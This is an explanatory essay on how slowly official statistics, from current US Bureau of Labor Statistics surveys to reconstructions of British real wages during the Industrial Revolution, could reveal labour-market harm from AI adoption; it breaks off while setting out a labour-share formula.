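# How Quickly Official Statistics Can Detect Labour-Market Harm from AI

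## The question and the statistics it depends on

Governments collect and publish labour-market statistics on how many people work, in what jobs and for what pay. In the United States, most of them come from the Department of Labor's Bureau of Labor Statistics. Central banks use these statistics to set interest rates, and legislatures use them to plan budgets and unemployment benefits. As firms have taken up AI systems that write, program and analyse, economists and officials have begun using the same statistics to study whether AI is reducing workers' jobs, pay or share of what the economy produces.

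Official statistics will show any labour-market harm from AI only after a detection delay, the time between the harm beginning and the statistics showing it clearly enough to act on. If the delay were a few months, a government could still pay for retraining or extend benefits while the affected workers were looking for their next job, but after ten years it could do little more than compensate them. In *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, a survey of US sources for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, Beech (2026) concluded that federal data cannot yet show conclusively whether or how AI is changing the labour market, which is compatible with a large effect, a small one or none.

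### Four kinds of harm

An employer can dismiss people, which is the harm most headlines are about. It can also leave posts empty or never create them, which harms people who never worked there. It can pay less for the same work. Its owners can also keep a larger share of the income the business generates, so that workers' share shrinks even though nobody's pay has fallen. Economists measure this with the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital and land. For a single firm, the equivalent is the wage bill divided by value added (sales minus what the firm buys from other firms).

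Each of these can happen without the others. An invented accounting firm has 100 staff, each paid $60,000 a year, and annual value added of $10 million. Its wage bill is $6 million, so its labour share is 60 per cent. In an ordinary year ten people leave and the firm hires ten to replace them. The table shows that ordinary year and four possible outcomes for the next year.

| | Dismissals | New hires | Staff at year's end | Average pay | Value added | Labour share |
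|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 0 | 10 | 100 | $60,000 | $10m | 60% |
| Lost jobs | 10 | 10 | 90 | $60,000 | $9m | 60% |
| Jobs never offered | 0 | 0 | 90 | $60,000 | $9m | 60% |
| Lower pay | 0 | 10 | 100 | $54,000 | $9m | 60% |
| Smaller labour share | 0 | 10 | 100 | $60,000 | $12m | 50% |

The arithmetic is a little artificial because in three of the rows value added falls in step with wages, as it might if the firm gave up a tenth of its clients or cut its fees. A firm that replaced staff with software would more likely keep its output, so its labour share would fall along with the jobs. Still, the table shows two difficulties. The firm ends with 90 staff whether it dismissed ten people or stopped hiring, so telling the two apart requires counts of dismissals and hires. The change in the bottom row would not appear in any figure on jobs or pay, because it is a distributional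 shift, a change in who receives income, which can happen with no change in total jobs or output.

Jobs and pay also move in opposite directions in real places. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *County Employment and Wages* (2026), Washington, DC, lost 4.5 per cent of its jobs between March 2025 and March 2026 while its average weekly wage rose 4.5 per cent. San Francisco gained 2.0 per cent in jobs while its average weekly wage fell 9.6 per cent. Neither is evidence about AI, because Washington's largest losses were in government and San Francisco's fall came mainly from pay in professional and business services. Average pay also changes with the mix of workers, so a city that loses its lowest-paid workers will have higher average pay even if nobody gets a rise.

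Whether workers are better off depends on prices as well as money pay. A price index is an average of prices, weighted by how much people spend on each thing. The real wage is money pay divided by a price index, and it measures what the pay can buy. US average hourly earnings rose 3.0 per cent in the year to November 2026. If prices had risen 4 per cent over the same months, the real wage would have fallen by about 1 per cent.

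### The main official sources

The question depends mainly on six US statistics, which differ as much in what they count as in how quickly they come out.

| Statistic | What it counts | How often | Usual delay after the period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey (Current Population Survey) | People, by whether they work, seek work or do neither; about 60,000 households | Monthly | About three weeks after the survey week |
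| Payroll survey (Current Employment Statistics) | Jobs on non-farm payrolls, hours and earnings, by industry; about 119,000 employers | Monthly | About three weeks after the pay period |
| Job openings and turnover survey | Openings, hires, quits and layoffs; about 21,000 workplaces | Monthly | About one month |
| Quarterly count from unemployment-insurance filings | Nearly all jobs and the wages paid in them, by county and industry | Quarterly | About five months |
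| Yearly occupation survey | Jobs and pay in about 830 occupations; about 1.1 million workplaces, sampled over three years | Yearly | Ten to twelve months |
| Weekly unemployment claims | People filing for unemployment benefit | Weekly | Five days for new claims |

The household and payroll surveys come out together in the monthly jobs report, typically on the third Friday after the survey period ends, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. They often disagree, partly because the household survey counts people and the payroll survey counts jobs, so a woman with two employers counts once in the first and twice in the second. The household survey also counts a self-employed translator without a registered company as employed, while the payroll survey leaves her out. The bureau's *Comparing employment from the BLS household and payroll surveys* sets out the differences.

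"Unemployed" has a narrow meaning in these figures. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Technical Note*, a person must have done no work in the survey week, be available for work, and have actively looked for a job in the previous four weeks. (People awaiting recall from a layoff need not have looked.) Anyone who did even an hour of paid work that week counts as employed. The unemployment rate can therefore fall while a smaller share of adults have jobs, as happened in the year to November 2026. The Bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports that unemployment fell from 4.5 to 4.0 per cent over that year, while the share of the adult population with a job slipped from 59.6 to 59.3 per cent. A smaller proportion of adults were working or looking for work, and in November 5.5 million people wanted a job but did not meet the definition of unemployed.

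Only the openings survey reports hires and layoffs separately, so it comes closest to measuring jobs that were never offered. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note*, the survey counts an opening only if a specific position exists, the work could start within 30 days, and the employer is recruiting from outside. The total therefore leaves out posts that managers decide not to create, and it doesn't show how many are missing. The survey also gives no detail by occupation. Its results come out fairly quickly, and the Bureau scheduled the July 2026 figures for 1 September.

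The quarterly count adds up employers' reports instead of relying on a sample. Employers must file these reports for unemployment insurance, the state-run schemes that pay benefits to people who lose their jobs. Statisticians call such data administrative records, meaning information collected to run a programme that researchers then reuse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *QCEW Overview* puts the count's coverage at more than 95 per cent of US jobs. Such a complete count takes time to produce, and Newsroom America's *Santa Clara, CA, Posts Largest County Wage Gain at 19.8%* (2026) reported that the figures for the first quarter of 2026 appeared on 28 August and those for the second quarter on 2 December.

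Anyone tracking a particular occupation, such as paralegals or programmers, will turn to the yearly occupation survey, the slowest of the six. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the May 2025 figures on 15 May 2026, in *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), after a government shutdown in the autumn delayed collection. Late March or April is more usual, according to Goldschlag in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a review for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. Beech gives a lag of about six months, which does not match the release dates. The data are also older than the publication date suggests. To get enough responses for 830 occupations, the Bureau pools six rounds of questionnaires, so the May 2025 estimates include answers from as far back as November 2022.

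Weekly claims, at the other extreme, are very fast but rather narrow. Independent contractors, people without a recent job and people who have used up their benefits cannot claim, and many eligible people do not know they can. Beech cites an agency estimate that in some years most unemployed people did not apply.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes pay data on a separate schedule. It set 21 July as the release date for second-quarter 2026 data on usual weekly earnings, and 31 July for the Employment Cost Index, which tracks what employers spend on pay and benefits. Its quarterly productivity release, which includes a labour share for the business sector, came later, with revised second-quarter figures due on 3 September.

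Britain has close equivalents to most of these. The Office for National Statistics runs a Labour Force Survey of households, surveys employers about vacancies, and collects pay details for a sample of employees once a year. With the tax authority, it also publishes a monthly count of employees from payroll-tax records, releasing an early estimate around the middle of the following month. Statistics Denmark also runs a labour force survey, but its monthly count of employees comes from a register to which employers report each person's pay. Researchers can link that register to the same person's age, education and earlier jobs, which in the United States requires several datasets and extensive permissions.

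### From the event to the response

After a harm occurs, it has to be recorded, and the data have to be published and revised. A signal larger than chance error then has to emerge and be attributed to a cause, and experts have to agree before anyone acts. An invented case shows where the delays occur.

A consulting firm employs 200 people. Every month two junior analysts leave and the firm hires two more. In late January the partners decide that an AI system can do most of the juniors' work, and they stop replacing those who leave. They don't lay anyone off or announce the decision. Federal law requires larger employers to give notice of mass layoffs, but a hiring freeze is not a layoff, and even those notices go to state and local governments, not the federal government.

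Surveys then record the decision patchily. The payroll survey covers the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, so the January figures miss the decision. In February the firm's payroll is two people shorter, but this enters the statistics only if the firm is in the sample, which covers about 26 per cent of payroll jobs. The openings survey has a much smaller sample, which probably does not include the firm either. The occupation survey will include the firm only if its turn falls in one of the May or November rounds. The graduates who would have taken the posts end up in different categories of the household survey. One keeps applying and counts as unemployed, another takes shifts in a café and counts as employed, and a third gives up looking, enrols for a master's degree and drops out of the labour force. None of them can claim unemployment benefit for a job they never had, so the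 weekly claims do not change.

If anything, the firm's pay figures improve. Junior analysts were its cheapest staff, and with fewer of them the average salary goes up.

The February jobs report, published in early March, about six weeks after the partners decided on the freeze, is the first that could contain any trace of it. February's openings and hires follow at the end of March. The quarterly count, which is certain to include the firm, arrives in late August, seven months after the freeze, but it sorts jobs by industry and county and so cannot show that the missing ones were junior. The occupation survey's estimates for that May appear the following spring, about fourteen months after the freeze, and five of the six rounds of answers behind them date from before it. The agency scales the results to recent employment totals, so the size of the workforce is up to date, but the staffing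 mix lags. On the survey's normal cycle, the first estimates based entirely on answers given after the freeze would come out more than four years after it.

The published figures also change during these months. The agency revises each payroll estimate in the two following months and again at a yearly benchmark, when it replaces the March estimate with the near-complete count.

Survey estimates also differ from the true figure by chance, depending on which employers the survey contacts, and the standard error is the typical size of that difference. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a 90 per cent margin of error, about 1.6 standard errors either way, or plus or minus 122,000 jobs for the monthly change in payroll employment. One standard error is therefore roughly 76,000 jobs. For November 2026 the agency reported a fall of 6,000. The true change could plausibly lie anywhere from a loss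 of 128,000 to a gain of 116,000, so the report does not establish whether employment rose or fell.

Two missing analysts are far too few to detect against that margin. About 61,000 firms of the same size would have to stop hiring in the same month for their combined shortfall to reach 122,000 jobs, and those firms would employ some 12 million people, or one in thirteen of the jobs in the quarterly count. Waiting helps, because the missing jobs add up each month and combining several months of data makes estimates more precise. Looking at a narrower group, such as analysts in their early twenties, makes the effect proportionally larger but leaves far fewer survey responses to measure it with. Goldschlag judges the household survey unsuitable for studying groups as narrow as programmers aged 22 to 25.

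People know months ahead when a figure will be published, but there is no set date for establishing what caused a change in it. Even if a fall in junior analysts' jobs becomes unmistakable, neither the household survey nor the occupation survey includes a question about AI. Researchers instead give each occupation an AI exposure score, which rates how much of its work AI could do or is being used to do, often starting from a federal database of the tasks in each job. They then check whether employment has fallen more in the occupations with high scores. If it has, AI is one possible cause among several. The consulting firm might have lost clients, or found that juniors learn little when everybody works from home. Goldschlag gives remote work as an example of another possible cause, since the occupations most exposed to AI may also be the ones where working from home is most common.

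Experts then have to agree, and so far they do not. Goldschlag lists studies that joined exposure scores to the same household survey and reached different conclusions. One, which Goldschlag co-wrote, found little difference in employment between more and less exposed workers, while another found that higher exposure was associated with lower employment, more unemployment and shorter hours. Both teams had access to the data within weeks of its collection, so more frequent publication would not have settled their disagreement, which is about how to measure exposure and which workers to compare.

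Acting on the evidence then takes more time. A legislature has to decide that the evidence justifies spending money, pass a law and set up a programme, which then has to find the people it is meant to help. In the consulting case they would be hard to find, because no record connects any particular graduate to the firm that did not hire her. Beech counts millions of American workers displaced by trade shocks over five decades and judges that both the data and the policies for responding were inadequate, even though many of those workers had lost a job at an identifiable factory on a known date.

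## When British wages rose, and when anyone could tell

During the Industrial Revolution, from about the 1760s to the 1830s, British industry adopted new machines, factories and, rather slowly, steam power. Output grew and some employers became very rich. Economists and historians have tried for more than a century to establish whether ordinary workers' pay bought more as a result, and from when. Their estimates of the date still differ by several decades. The case is extreme because the statistics were so poor, but it gives some idea of how long a detection delay can last.

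### What contemporaries could see

In the 1830s nobody could have calculated a national real wage, because nobody regularly collected data on wages. The government did publish average grain prices every week, since the duty on imported grain depended on them, and bread was the largest item in many workers' budgets. Parliamentary committees asked about pay when a trade petitioned for help or when poor relief became expensive, and the census, taken every ten years from 1801, did not record earnings.

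With so little evidence, well-informed people reached opposite conclusions. George Porter, who ran the statistical department of the Board of Trade, argued in *The Progress of the Nation* (1836–43) that the condition of the people had improved. The economist David Ricardo had argued for years that machinery benefited workers, but he publicly reversed his position in 1821. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think that observations of the cotton industry probably influenced the change.

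Friedrich Engels lived in Manchester from late 1842 to 1844 and published *The Condition of the Working Class in England* in German in 1845, with an English translation following in 1887. He relied on visits to the slums, newspapers and official reports, and concluded that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. But he had arrived just after the worst of a severe slump, and no evidence available at the time could have shown whether the hardship he saw reflected a few bad years or a bad half-century. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) sets out a widely used modern series in which real earnings rose about 17 per cent between 1840 and 1850, against 9 per cent in the whole fifty years from 1780 to 1830. If that series is right, the most famous report of stagnant pay was published just as the stagnation was ending.

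The British government began to measure pay systematically only in 1886, when the Board of Trade set up a labour statistics bureau and took its first wage census. The Board's monthly *Labour Gazette* started in 1893, and an official cost-of-living index, needed to work out real wages, followed in 1914. Every date that historians now propose for when real wages began to rise falls decades before any official series could have shown the rise.

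### A century of estimates

Around 1900, two statisticians, Arthur Bowley and George Wood, were the first to reconstruct the missing figures, using old wage books, surveys and parliamentary papers. Bowley's 1898 index of farm wages was still the only national series for 1770 to 1849 when Clark assessed it about a century later in *Farm Wages and Living Standards in the Industrial Revolution*. Clark thought it well founded after 1824. For the earlier years, which include most of the Industrial Revolution, Bowley had relied heavily on interpolating between the years for which evidence survived.

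Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson published the most influential optimistic estimate in 1983. According to an overview on the economics site Econlib, they adjusted the money wages of several broad groups of manual and white-collar workers from 1755 to 1851, using a cost-of-living index meant to reflect working-class budgets. They found that manual workers' real wages grew slowly until about 1819 and then doubled by 1851.

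Charles Feinstein answered in 1998 with new figures for both earnings and prices. After allowing for unemployment, family size and the costs of living in towns, he estimated that the living standard of the average working-class family rose by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s. On that view, sustained gains came only in the 1850s.

Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, gave a more optimistic account based on eight centuries of building workers' wages, in which real wages had no trend before 1800 and rose afterwards. Allen, in *Pessimism Preserved* (2007), compared Clark's and Feinstein's price indexes source by source, combined what seemed the best parts of each, and got a result much closer to Feinstein's. In 2009 Allen gave the name Engels' pause to roughly the first four decades of the nineteenth century, when British output per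 worker grew and real wages hardly did. By Allen's account, real wages kept pace with output after that.

*Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018) dates the turn more than two centuries earlier. Humphries and Weisdorf collected 6,800 payments to men hired by the year, so they did not have to guess how many days a labourer worked each year. The real incomes they calculated rise from the late sixteenth century with only small setbacks, the worst of them during the wars with France in the 1790s. But they also found that an unskilled man's earnings could not keep a wife and three children at a "respectable" standard until the nineteenth century.

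*Predictive Modeling the Past* (Paker, Stephenson and Wallis, 2025, revised February 2026) provides the newest wage series but does not date the upturn in wages. It uses machine learning to re-estimate day rates from Clark's building records, which cuts the standard errors by 60 per cent or more. Because there is no agreed figure for days worked, it does not estimate annual real wages or living standards. Its clearest finding on this period is that pay in the industrialising north began to catch up with London's only in the 1770s, and that the gap in real incomes did not close until after 1800.

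| Study | Whose pay | Sustained gains begin | Real-wage rise, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindert and Williamson (1983) | Manual and white-collar workers | About 1820 | Not in Crafts's comparison |
| Feinstein (1998) | Manual workers | 1850s | 12% |
| Clark (2005, with a 2010 update) | Building workers in 2005, a wider group in 2010 | About 1800 | 46.5% (2010 figures) |
| Allen (2007, 2009) | Manual workers, from Feinstein's earnings | About 1840 | 18% |
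| Humphries and Weisdorf (2018) | Unskilled men hired by the year | Late 1500s | 35% |
| Paker and colleagues (2026 revision) | Building workers, by the day | No date | No estimate |

Crafts compares these four percentages, and the highest is almost four times the lowest. Over sixty years, they amount to growth of between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent a year, a difference nobody could have felt from one year to the next. But it determines whether wages kept up with output per worker, which rose by about 39 per cent over the same period. Feinstein's and Allen's figures put wages far behind output, Humphries and Weisdorf's put them slightly behind, and Clark's put them ahead, which would mean there was no pause to explain. Crafts saw no good reason to prefer the wage data behind the two higher estimates, so he kept Allen's series and compared it with newer output figures.

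That comparison also gives a rough idea of what a good statistical office would have seen, had one existed. With both series set to 100 in 1770, output per worker was 9 points ahead of real wages in 1810. The gap fell to 4 points in 1820, rose to 10 in 1830 and 17 in 1840, then fell to 5 in 1850. An official who raised the alarm in 1810 would have seemed mistaken by 1820. The gap did not become too large to dispute until about 1840, when it was close to its end.

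Feinstein pointed out that the choice between dating the turn to around 1820 and around 1860 makes a difference of forty years, which is longer than a working life. If Lindert and Williamson are right, a girl who went into a cotton mill at ten in 1820 saw manual workers' pay rise through her whole career, but if Feinstein is right, she was in her forties before any steady improvement began. She may not have lived that long, since life expectancy at birth was about forty.

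### Losses that nobody disputes

Handloom weavers, who made cloth at home on hand-operated looms, fared very differently from the average worker. When machines took over spinning in the late eighteenth century, yarn became cheap and plentiful, and merchants needed far more people to weave it. Weavers' weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, according to figures that Wood compiled in 1910 and Crafts quotes. By 1830 it was back to 75 pence. Prices also fell between 1805 and 1830, but by much less than three-quarters. Weavers' real pay more than halved between 1806 and 1820 alone.

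The fall was so large that the choice of price index hardly matters. Historians may disagree over whether the weavers lost 55 or 65 per cent, but none would conclude that they gained. Contemporaries could see the fall too, because merchants paid by the piece and everyone in a weaving town knew when the rate dropped. In 1807, two years after the peak, well over 100,000 people signed a petition for a legal minimum wage, and the House of Commons rejected the proposal the following year. Parliamentary committees heard evidence from weavers again in 1834 and 1835, and a royal commission on their condition sat from 1837 to 1841 but offered them very little. Detection took perhaps two years for this group, but an effective response never came.

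Employment figures would have suggested that handloom weaving in Britain was thriving in 1820, when weavers' pay had already collapsed. There were 240,000 handloom weavers that year, up from 37,000 in 1780. Their number fell only later, to 43,000 by 1850. The cause of the fall in pay is disputed. MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) attributes it to the power loom, which it describes as spreading through Britain between 1800 and 1820. Yet Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, and some historians give more weight to the many newcomers drawn in by the earlier high pay.

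Hardly any of this would have shown in the national average. In a workforce of very roughly six million, 240,000 weavers were about one worker in twenty-five. If they earned about the average at the start, halving their pay would lower the average by 2 per cent over the fourteen years from 1806 to 1820. The lowest and highest estimates in the table diverge by about 6 per cent in a typical fourteen years. The effect of the weavers' ruin on the average is therefore smaller than the disagreement between estimates, so harm to a group can be plain while the average is still disputed.

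The hand-spinners, mostly women, whose work the spinning machines destroyed were harder to see than the weavers. Sarah O'Connor's Financial Times column *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* (2026) cites Benjamin Schneider's estimate that hand-spinning had employed nearly one in six women and children, or 8 per cent of the whole population, and that it vanished in little more than fifty years. New jobs appeared, but often not for the same people. Many of the women found only seasonal farm work and some found none. The spinners had worked at home, and the building wages behind Clark's series exclude women, as Paker and colleagues acknowledge, so that series could not have recorded their loss.

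Protest is another possible signal, though a crude one. Crafts cites evidence that the spread of threshing machines, which had wiped out many farm labourers' winter earnings, led to the Captain Swing riots of 1830–32, in which labourers smashed the machines. But The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) notes that England had fewer riots at the start of the nineteenth century, when the pause was well under way, than in later decades of fast-rising real wages.

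### The same history in arguments about AI

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist who studies automation, put this episode at the centre of the current debate with *The Technology Trap* (2019). He contrasted a 46 per cent rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840 with a 12 per cent rise in real wages, a ratio of 3.8. On Crafts's figures, which start in 1770, the ratio by 1840 was 1.6. The starker version has been repeated more widely. Fortune's *Why your boss loves AI and you hate it* (2026) describes workers' pay as stagnating for more than fifty years, and an article in the IMF's magazine (2025) treats Allen's pattern as established. By contrast, ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), from a Washington think tank that favours faster adoption of new technology, calls the story "at best contested and, at worst, simply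 wrong". ITIF worries that legislators who expect a generation of poverty will not want to speed AI up.

Sources date the pause differently. The MIT Stone Center describes real wages as largely flat from the late 1700s into the 1820s, and The Economist gives 1790 to 1840. Acemoglu and Johnson think prosperity spread more widely only after about 1850. Humphries and Weisdorf say the usual account, which they challenge, dates the pause from about 1650 to 1830. Crafts suggested that the phrase, if worth keeping, fits the late eighteenth century better, partly because of a dispute over labour's share of income.

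O'Connor thinks this debate focuses on the wrong evidence. The data are patchy and unreliable, and O'Connor sees little reason to expect wages to behave the same way again, because Britain then had no universal suffrage, legal trade unions or modern welfare state. Wage series also miss much of what workers fought over, such as their health, hours and independence. O'Connor would rather people read the novels of the period, a suggestion from Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre that tracks AI's effect on jobs.

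The complaint about the data is fair. Clark's collection, the largest of its kind, has on average thirteen labourers' wages for each year. That is far too little to justify citing a 12 per cent rise, or a 46.5 per cent one, as a forecast of what AI will do to pay, even for people who find the history reassuring. The objection is weaker when the history is used to show how long measurement took, because the patchy records are part of the evidence. Nor does it cast doubt on the weavers' loss, which was far too large for gaps in the records to hide. The patchiness does limit the comparison with today in one respect, because a government that surveys 119,000 employers every month should not need a century to notice that average pay has stalled.

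The Economist disputes the parallel on different grounds. Wage growth during the pause was slow, but no slower than in the half-century before it, and the mix of occupations changed little until the 1850s. The number of people in work grew from 4.5 million to 12 million between 1760 and 1860, but the population grew about as fast, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The stronger argument is that wages would otherwise have fallen. Population growth had always pushed wages down, and Crafts calculated that, on the old pattern, the growth of 1770 to 1820 would have cut real wages by about a quarter. They rose by 12 per cent instead. The period therefore looks like decades of near-stagnation when compared with what workers had before, but a considerable success when compared with what they would otherwise have had. Better wage data would not settle which comparison is right.

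The Economist expects the first signs of disruption from AI to be fast productivity growth alongside weak real wage growth, with a jump in profits and heavy job losses in many industries. Apart from the job losses, these are all national totals or averages, and a trade the size of handloom weaving could collapse without changing them much. The magazine also expects the disruption to show up in a recession, because that is when firms cut the jobs they no longer need. Engels reached Manchester during a slump, when job losses from a new technology are hardest to tell apart from other job losses.

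## Why the British estimates kept changing

The historians who disagree about British real wages have worked largely from the same kinds of record, such as builders' accounts, farm books and household budgets. Their answers differ because calculating a real wage takes several steps, and the records are incomplete at each one. The historian has to choose how to turn a day's pay into a year's, whose pay to include and which prices to use in the index that pay is divided by. Errors at different steps can compound, so if one historian's pay figures are 10 per cent too high and the price index is 10 per cent too low, the real wage comes out 22 per cent too high.

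### What families bought

Average money pay in Britain was lower in 1850 than during the Napoleonic Wars. Feinstein estimated that it fell from 100 in 1808–12 to 88 around the middle of the century. Workers could gain only because prices fell further than pay, so the size of the gain depends almost entirely on the price index. Feinstein's price index fell from 100 to 67, which gives a real gain of 31 per cent (88/67 = 1.31). If prices had halved, the gain would have been 76 per cent.

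Feinstein began with an earlier index in which the cost of living fell by 51.0 per cent between 1810–14 and 1849–51. Step by step, Feinstein changed the weights and the treatment of potatoes, oatmeal, drink, clothing and rent, which reduced the fall to 37.4 per cent. A worker whose money pay never changed would have been able to buy slightly more than twice as much by 1850 on the first index, but only 60 per cent more on the last.

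An index can change this much because the prices in it moved so differently. Machine-made cloth became far cheaper in these decades, while town rents did not. Suppose that food fell by 40 per cent and clothing by 60 per cent, and that rent rose by 20 per cent. One historian assumes that families spent 65 per cent of their money on food, 25 per cent on clothing and 10 per cent on rent, and finds that the price index fell from 100 to 61. Another swaps the weights for clothing and rent and gets 73. If money pay fell from 100 to 88, the first would report a real gain of 44 per cent and the second a gain of 21 per cent, from the same price records.

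Food raises the same problem, because poor families did not eat what better-off workers ate. Humphries and Weisdorf give the cost of two baskets of goods that Allen devised for one adult. The "respectability" basket has bread, beer and some meat, and the "bare bones" basket has oatmeal, beans and very little meat. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, the respectability basket rose in price by 36 per cent and the bare bones basket by only 11 per cent. Farm labourers' day rates rose by 55 per cent over the same period, so their real gain was about 14 per cent if they lived on the respectability basket throughout and about 40 per cent if they lived on the bare bones basket. Neither figure fits families that switched between bread and oatmeal as prices changed, as many probably did.

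The estimates also depend on the choice of years, since bad harvests and war could raise food prices sharply. In Humphries and Weisdorf's yearly table, a man hired by the year could buy 2.47 respectability baskets in 1812, 3.52 in 1815 and 4.03 in 1850. His gain by 1850 is therefore 63 per cent if measured from 1812 but 14 per cent if measured from 1815. Humphries and Weisdorf estimated his money income only once for each decade, so all of the improvement between 1812 and 1815 comes from cheaper goods. Averaging over several years, as Feinstein did, reduces the problem, but an average for 1810–14 still consists mostly of expensive wartime years.

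Clark and Feinstein also disagreed about prices. Allen combined their two price indexes, judging that some of Clark's innovations were improvements but that many "degrade the price index". Applying the combined index to Feinstein's money wages raised the estimated growth in real wages between 1780 and 1840 from 12 per cent to 18 per cent. Because the money wages were the same, this difference comes from prices alone. Clark's later estimate was 46.5 per cent, and part of the remaining gap comes from different evidence about pay.

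A newer index may improve the weights without settling the dispute over prices. The Economic History Society's *Household consumption and the consumer price index, England, 1260-1869* describes it. The index has 33 categories of spending, including potatoes, sugar, tea and furniture, with spending shares drawn partly from household budgets and reports of what families owned. It is chained, meaning that it measures each short period with that period's own spending pattern and multiplies the results together, so the spending pattern of 1740 is not applied to 1840. But it takes its prices from Allen's and Clark's existing series, so any fault in those prices remains.

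### How many days people worked

Most surviving wage records give daily pay. To convert this into a year's income, historians have usually assumed that people worked 250 days a year, which is a five-day week with two weeks off. Almost nobody thinks the number of days worked stayed constant for centuries. If it rose during the Industrial Revolution, incomes rose faster than day rates, and the usual series understate the gain.

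Pay for a whole year does not depend on the assumption of 250 working days. Many of the men in Humphries and Weisdorf's records received board and lodging as well as cash, so Humphries and Weisdorf added the cost of a respectability basket. They then divided annual income by the daily wage for farm labour to find how many days a day labourer would have had to work to earn the same. In the 1780s, a man hired by the year received the equivalent of 4,054 pence and a day labourer earned 13.29 pence a day, which implies 305 days.

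| Unskilled men | 1780s | 1840s | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day rate (pence) | 13.29 | 20.65 | +55% |
| Cost of respectability basket (pence a day) | 3.84 | 5.21 | +36% |
| Baskets bought, assuming 250 days at the day rate | 2.37 | 2.71 | +14% |
| Baskets bought, from annual contracts | 2.89 | 3.83 | +33% |
| Days of work implied | 305 | 353 | +16% |
| Annual payments in the data | 152 | 20 | |

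The two estimates of the gain, 14 and 33 per cent, use the same prices. They differ only because of the 48 extra days.

The last figure for days is hard to believe as an average. Someone who worked six days a week without a holiday would work 313 days a year, and the highest independent estimate that Humphries and Weisdorf cite for the period, from Hans-Joachim Voth's research, is about 330. Some farm servants looked after animals on Sundays, but ordinary day labourers probably had more than twelve days off a year. If the true number in the 1840s was 330, the gain from the 1780s shrinks to about 24 per cent. At 313 it shrinks to about 17 per cent, almost the same as Allen's estimate for roughly the same period. There are only 20 payments for the 1840s, so a few unusually generous employers could account for much of the excess.

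The method also assumes that day labourers and annual servants earned the same over a year, on the reasoning that workers would have moved to whichever job paid better until the difference disappeared. Humphries and Weisdorf tested this by supposing that day labourers earned 5 per cent more, as compensation for the risk of having no work, and their trend hardly changed. However, they kept the premium at 5 per cent from about 1700 onwards, so the test could not show how the trend would change if the premium had grown or shrunk during the Industrial Revolution, the period when it matters most.

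The way board and lodging are valued is another weakness. Humphries and Weisdorf use the same basket of goods to value a servant's keep and to adjust for prices, so his keep always equals one basket, however well or badly his employer fed him. All measured growth therefore comes from the cash part of his pay. They compared their figures with cases in which employers paid cash instead of board. The match was fairly good, but for the 1790s they had only one source, and it gave an income 22 per cent above their estimate.

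Even if the 33 per cent is right, it isn't clearly good news for the workers. On these figures, a man's annual earnings bought a third more, but a day's work bought only about 14 per cent more. The remaining gain came from giving up 48 days of rest a year. Humphries and Weisdorf leave open whether people chose to work more to buy the new goods on sale or had to because they had more children to feed or less land of their own.

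### Whose income counted

Feinstein's lower figure for families, a gain of under 15 per cent, came from adjusting the pay series for things that wage books omit. None of the adjustments has to be large. If a real wage rises from 100 to 130, adjustments that together take 12 per cent off the final figure reduce the gain from 30 per cent to about 14 per cent.

Unemployment is the simplest reason the estimates changed. An employer's accounts list only the men who worked, so a carpenter who spends the winter without a job is missing from them and does not lower the average wage. If the rate of pay rises by 10 per cent while the number in work falls from 95 to 88 in every hundred, income per worker, including those without jobs, goes up by only 2 per cent.

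Dependants matter because a wage had to feed a family. Britain's population grew younger until the 1820s, so each earner had more children to support. Women's earnings could also raise or lower a family's income. If a father's wage rose by two shillings a week while the mother's earnings from spinning fell by three, the family was worse off, although a series of men's wages would show an improvement.

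Ireland had been part of the United Kingdom since 1801, and in 1841 it was home to about three in ten of the kingdom's people, most of them very poor. Historians' estimates of average wages are therefore lower for the United Kingdom than for Great Britain, which excludes Ireland. Either measure is reasonable, but people often quote the results as if both described "Britain".

Moving to a town could raise a man's pay without making him much better off. According to Humphries and Weisdorf, Clark once estimated that building workers in towns earned up to 25 per cent more than farm workers, but that rent and other urban costs offset most of the difference. Suppose a farm labourer earning 100 pence a week moves to a town where he earns 125 and living costs are 20 per cent higher. The wage series shows a rise of 25 per cent, but his real pay has risen by only 4 per cent. Because towns were growing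 quickly, an index that used the same prices for everyone would have counted many such moves as higher living standards. Feinstein's allowance for towns lowers the estimated gain for this reason, but it is among the harder adjustments to check, because nobody recorded what a typical family gave up by living in a crowded street with bad water.

Workers may also have received less than the sums in the accounts, because building contractors often charged a client more for a man's labour than they paid him. Clark multiplied the recorded day rates by 0.905 to allow for this, while Paker and colleagues cite evidence that in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries the recorded rates were perhaps 20 to 30 per cent above what workers got. If contractors kept a constant fraction, only the estimated level of wages would be wrong, but if the fraction changed, as it may well have done when building firms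 changed, the estimated growth would be wrong too.

### Consumer prices, output prices and labour's share

Allen and Crafts used the same figures for money pay but reached opposite conclusions about labour's share of national income. Allen estimated that it fell from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 44.4 per cent in 1860, which would mean that the owners of capital took a much larger share of output. Crafts estimated that it rose to 60.2 per cent.

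To write labour's share as a formula, let w be average money pay, L the number of workers, Y the quantity of goods and services produced and p their price. Then:

labour share = (w × L) ÷ (p × Y) = (w ÷ p) ÷ (Y ÷ L)

The second version compares pay with output per worker. Historians who know the share in one year can use it to work out the share in any other:

share in year t = share in base year × (growth factor of w ÷ p) ÷ (growth factor of Y ÷ L)

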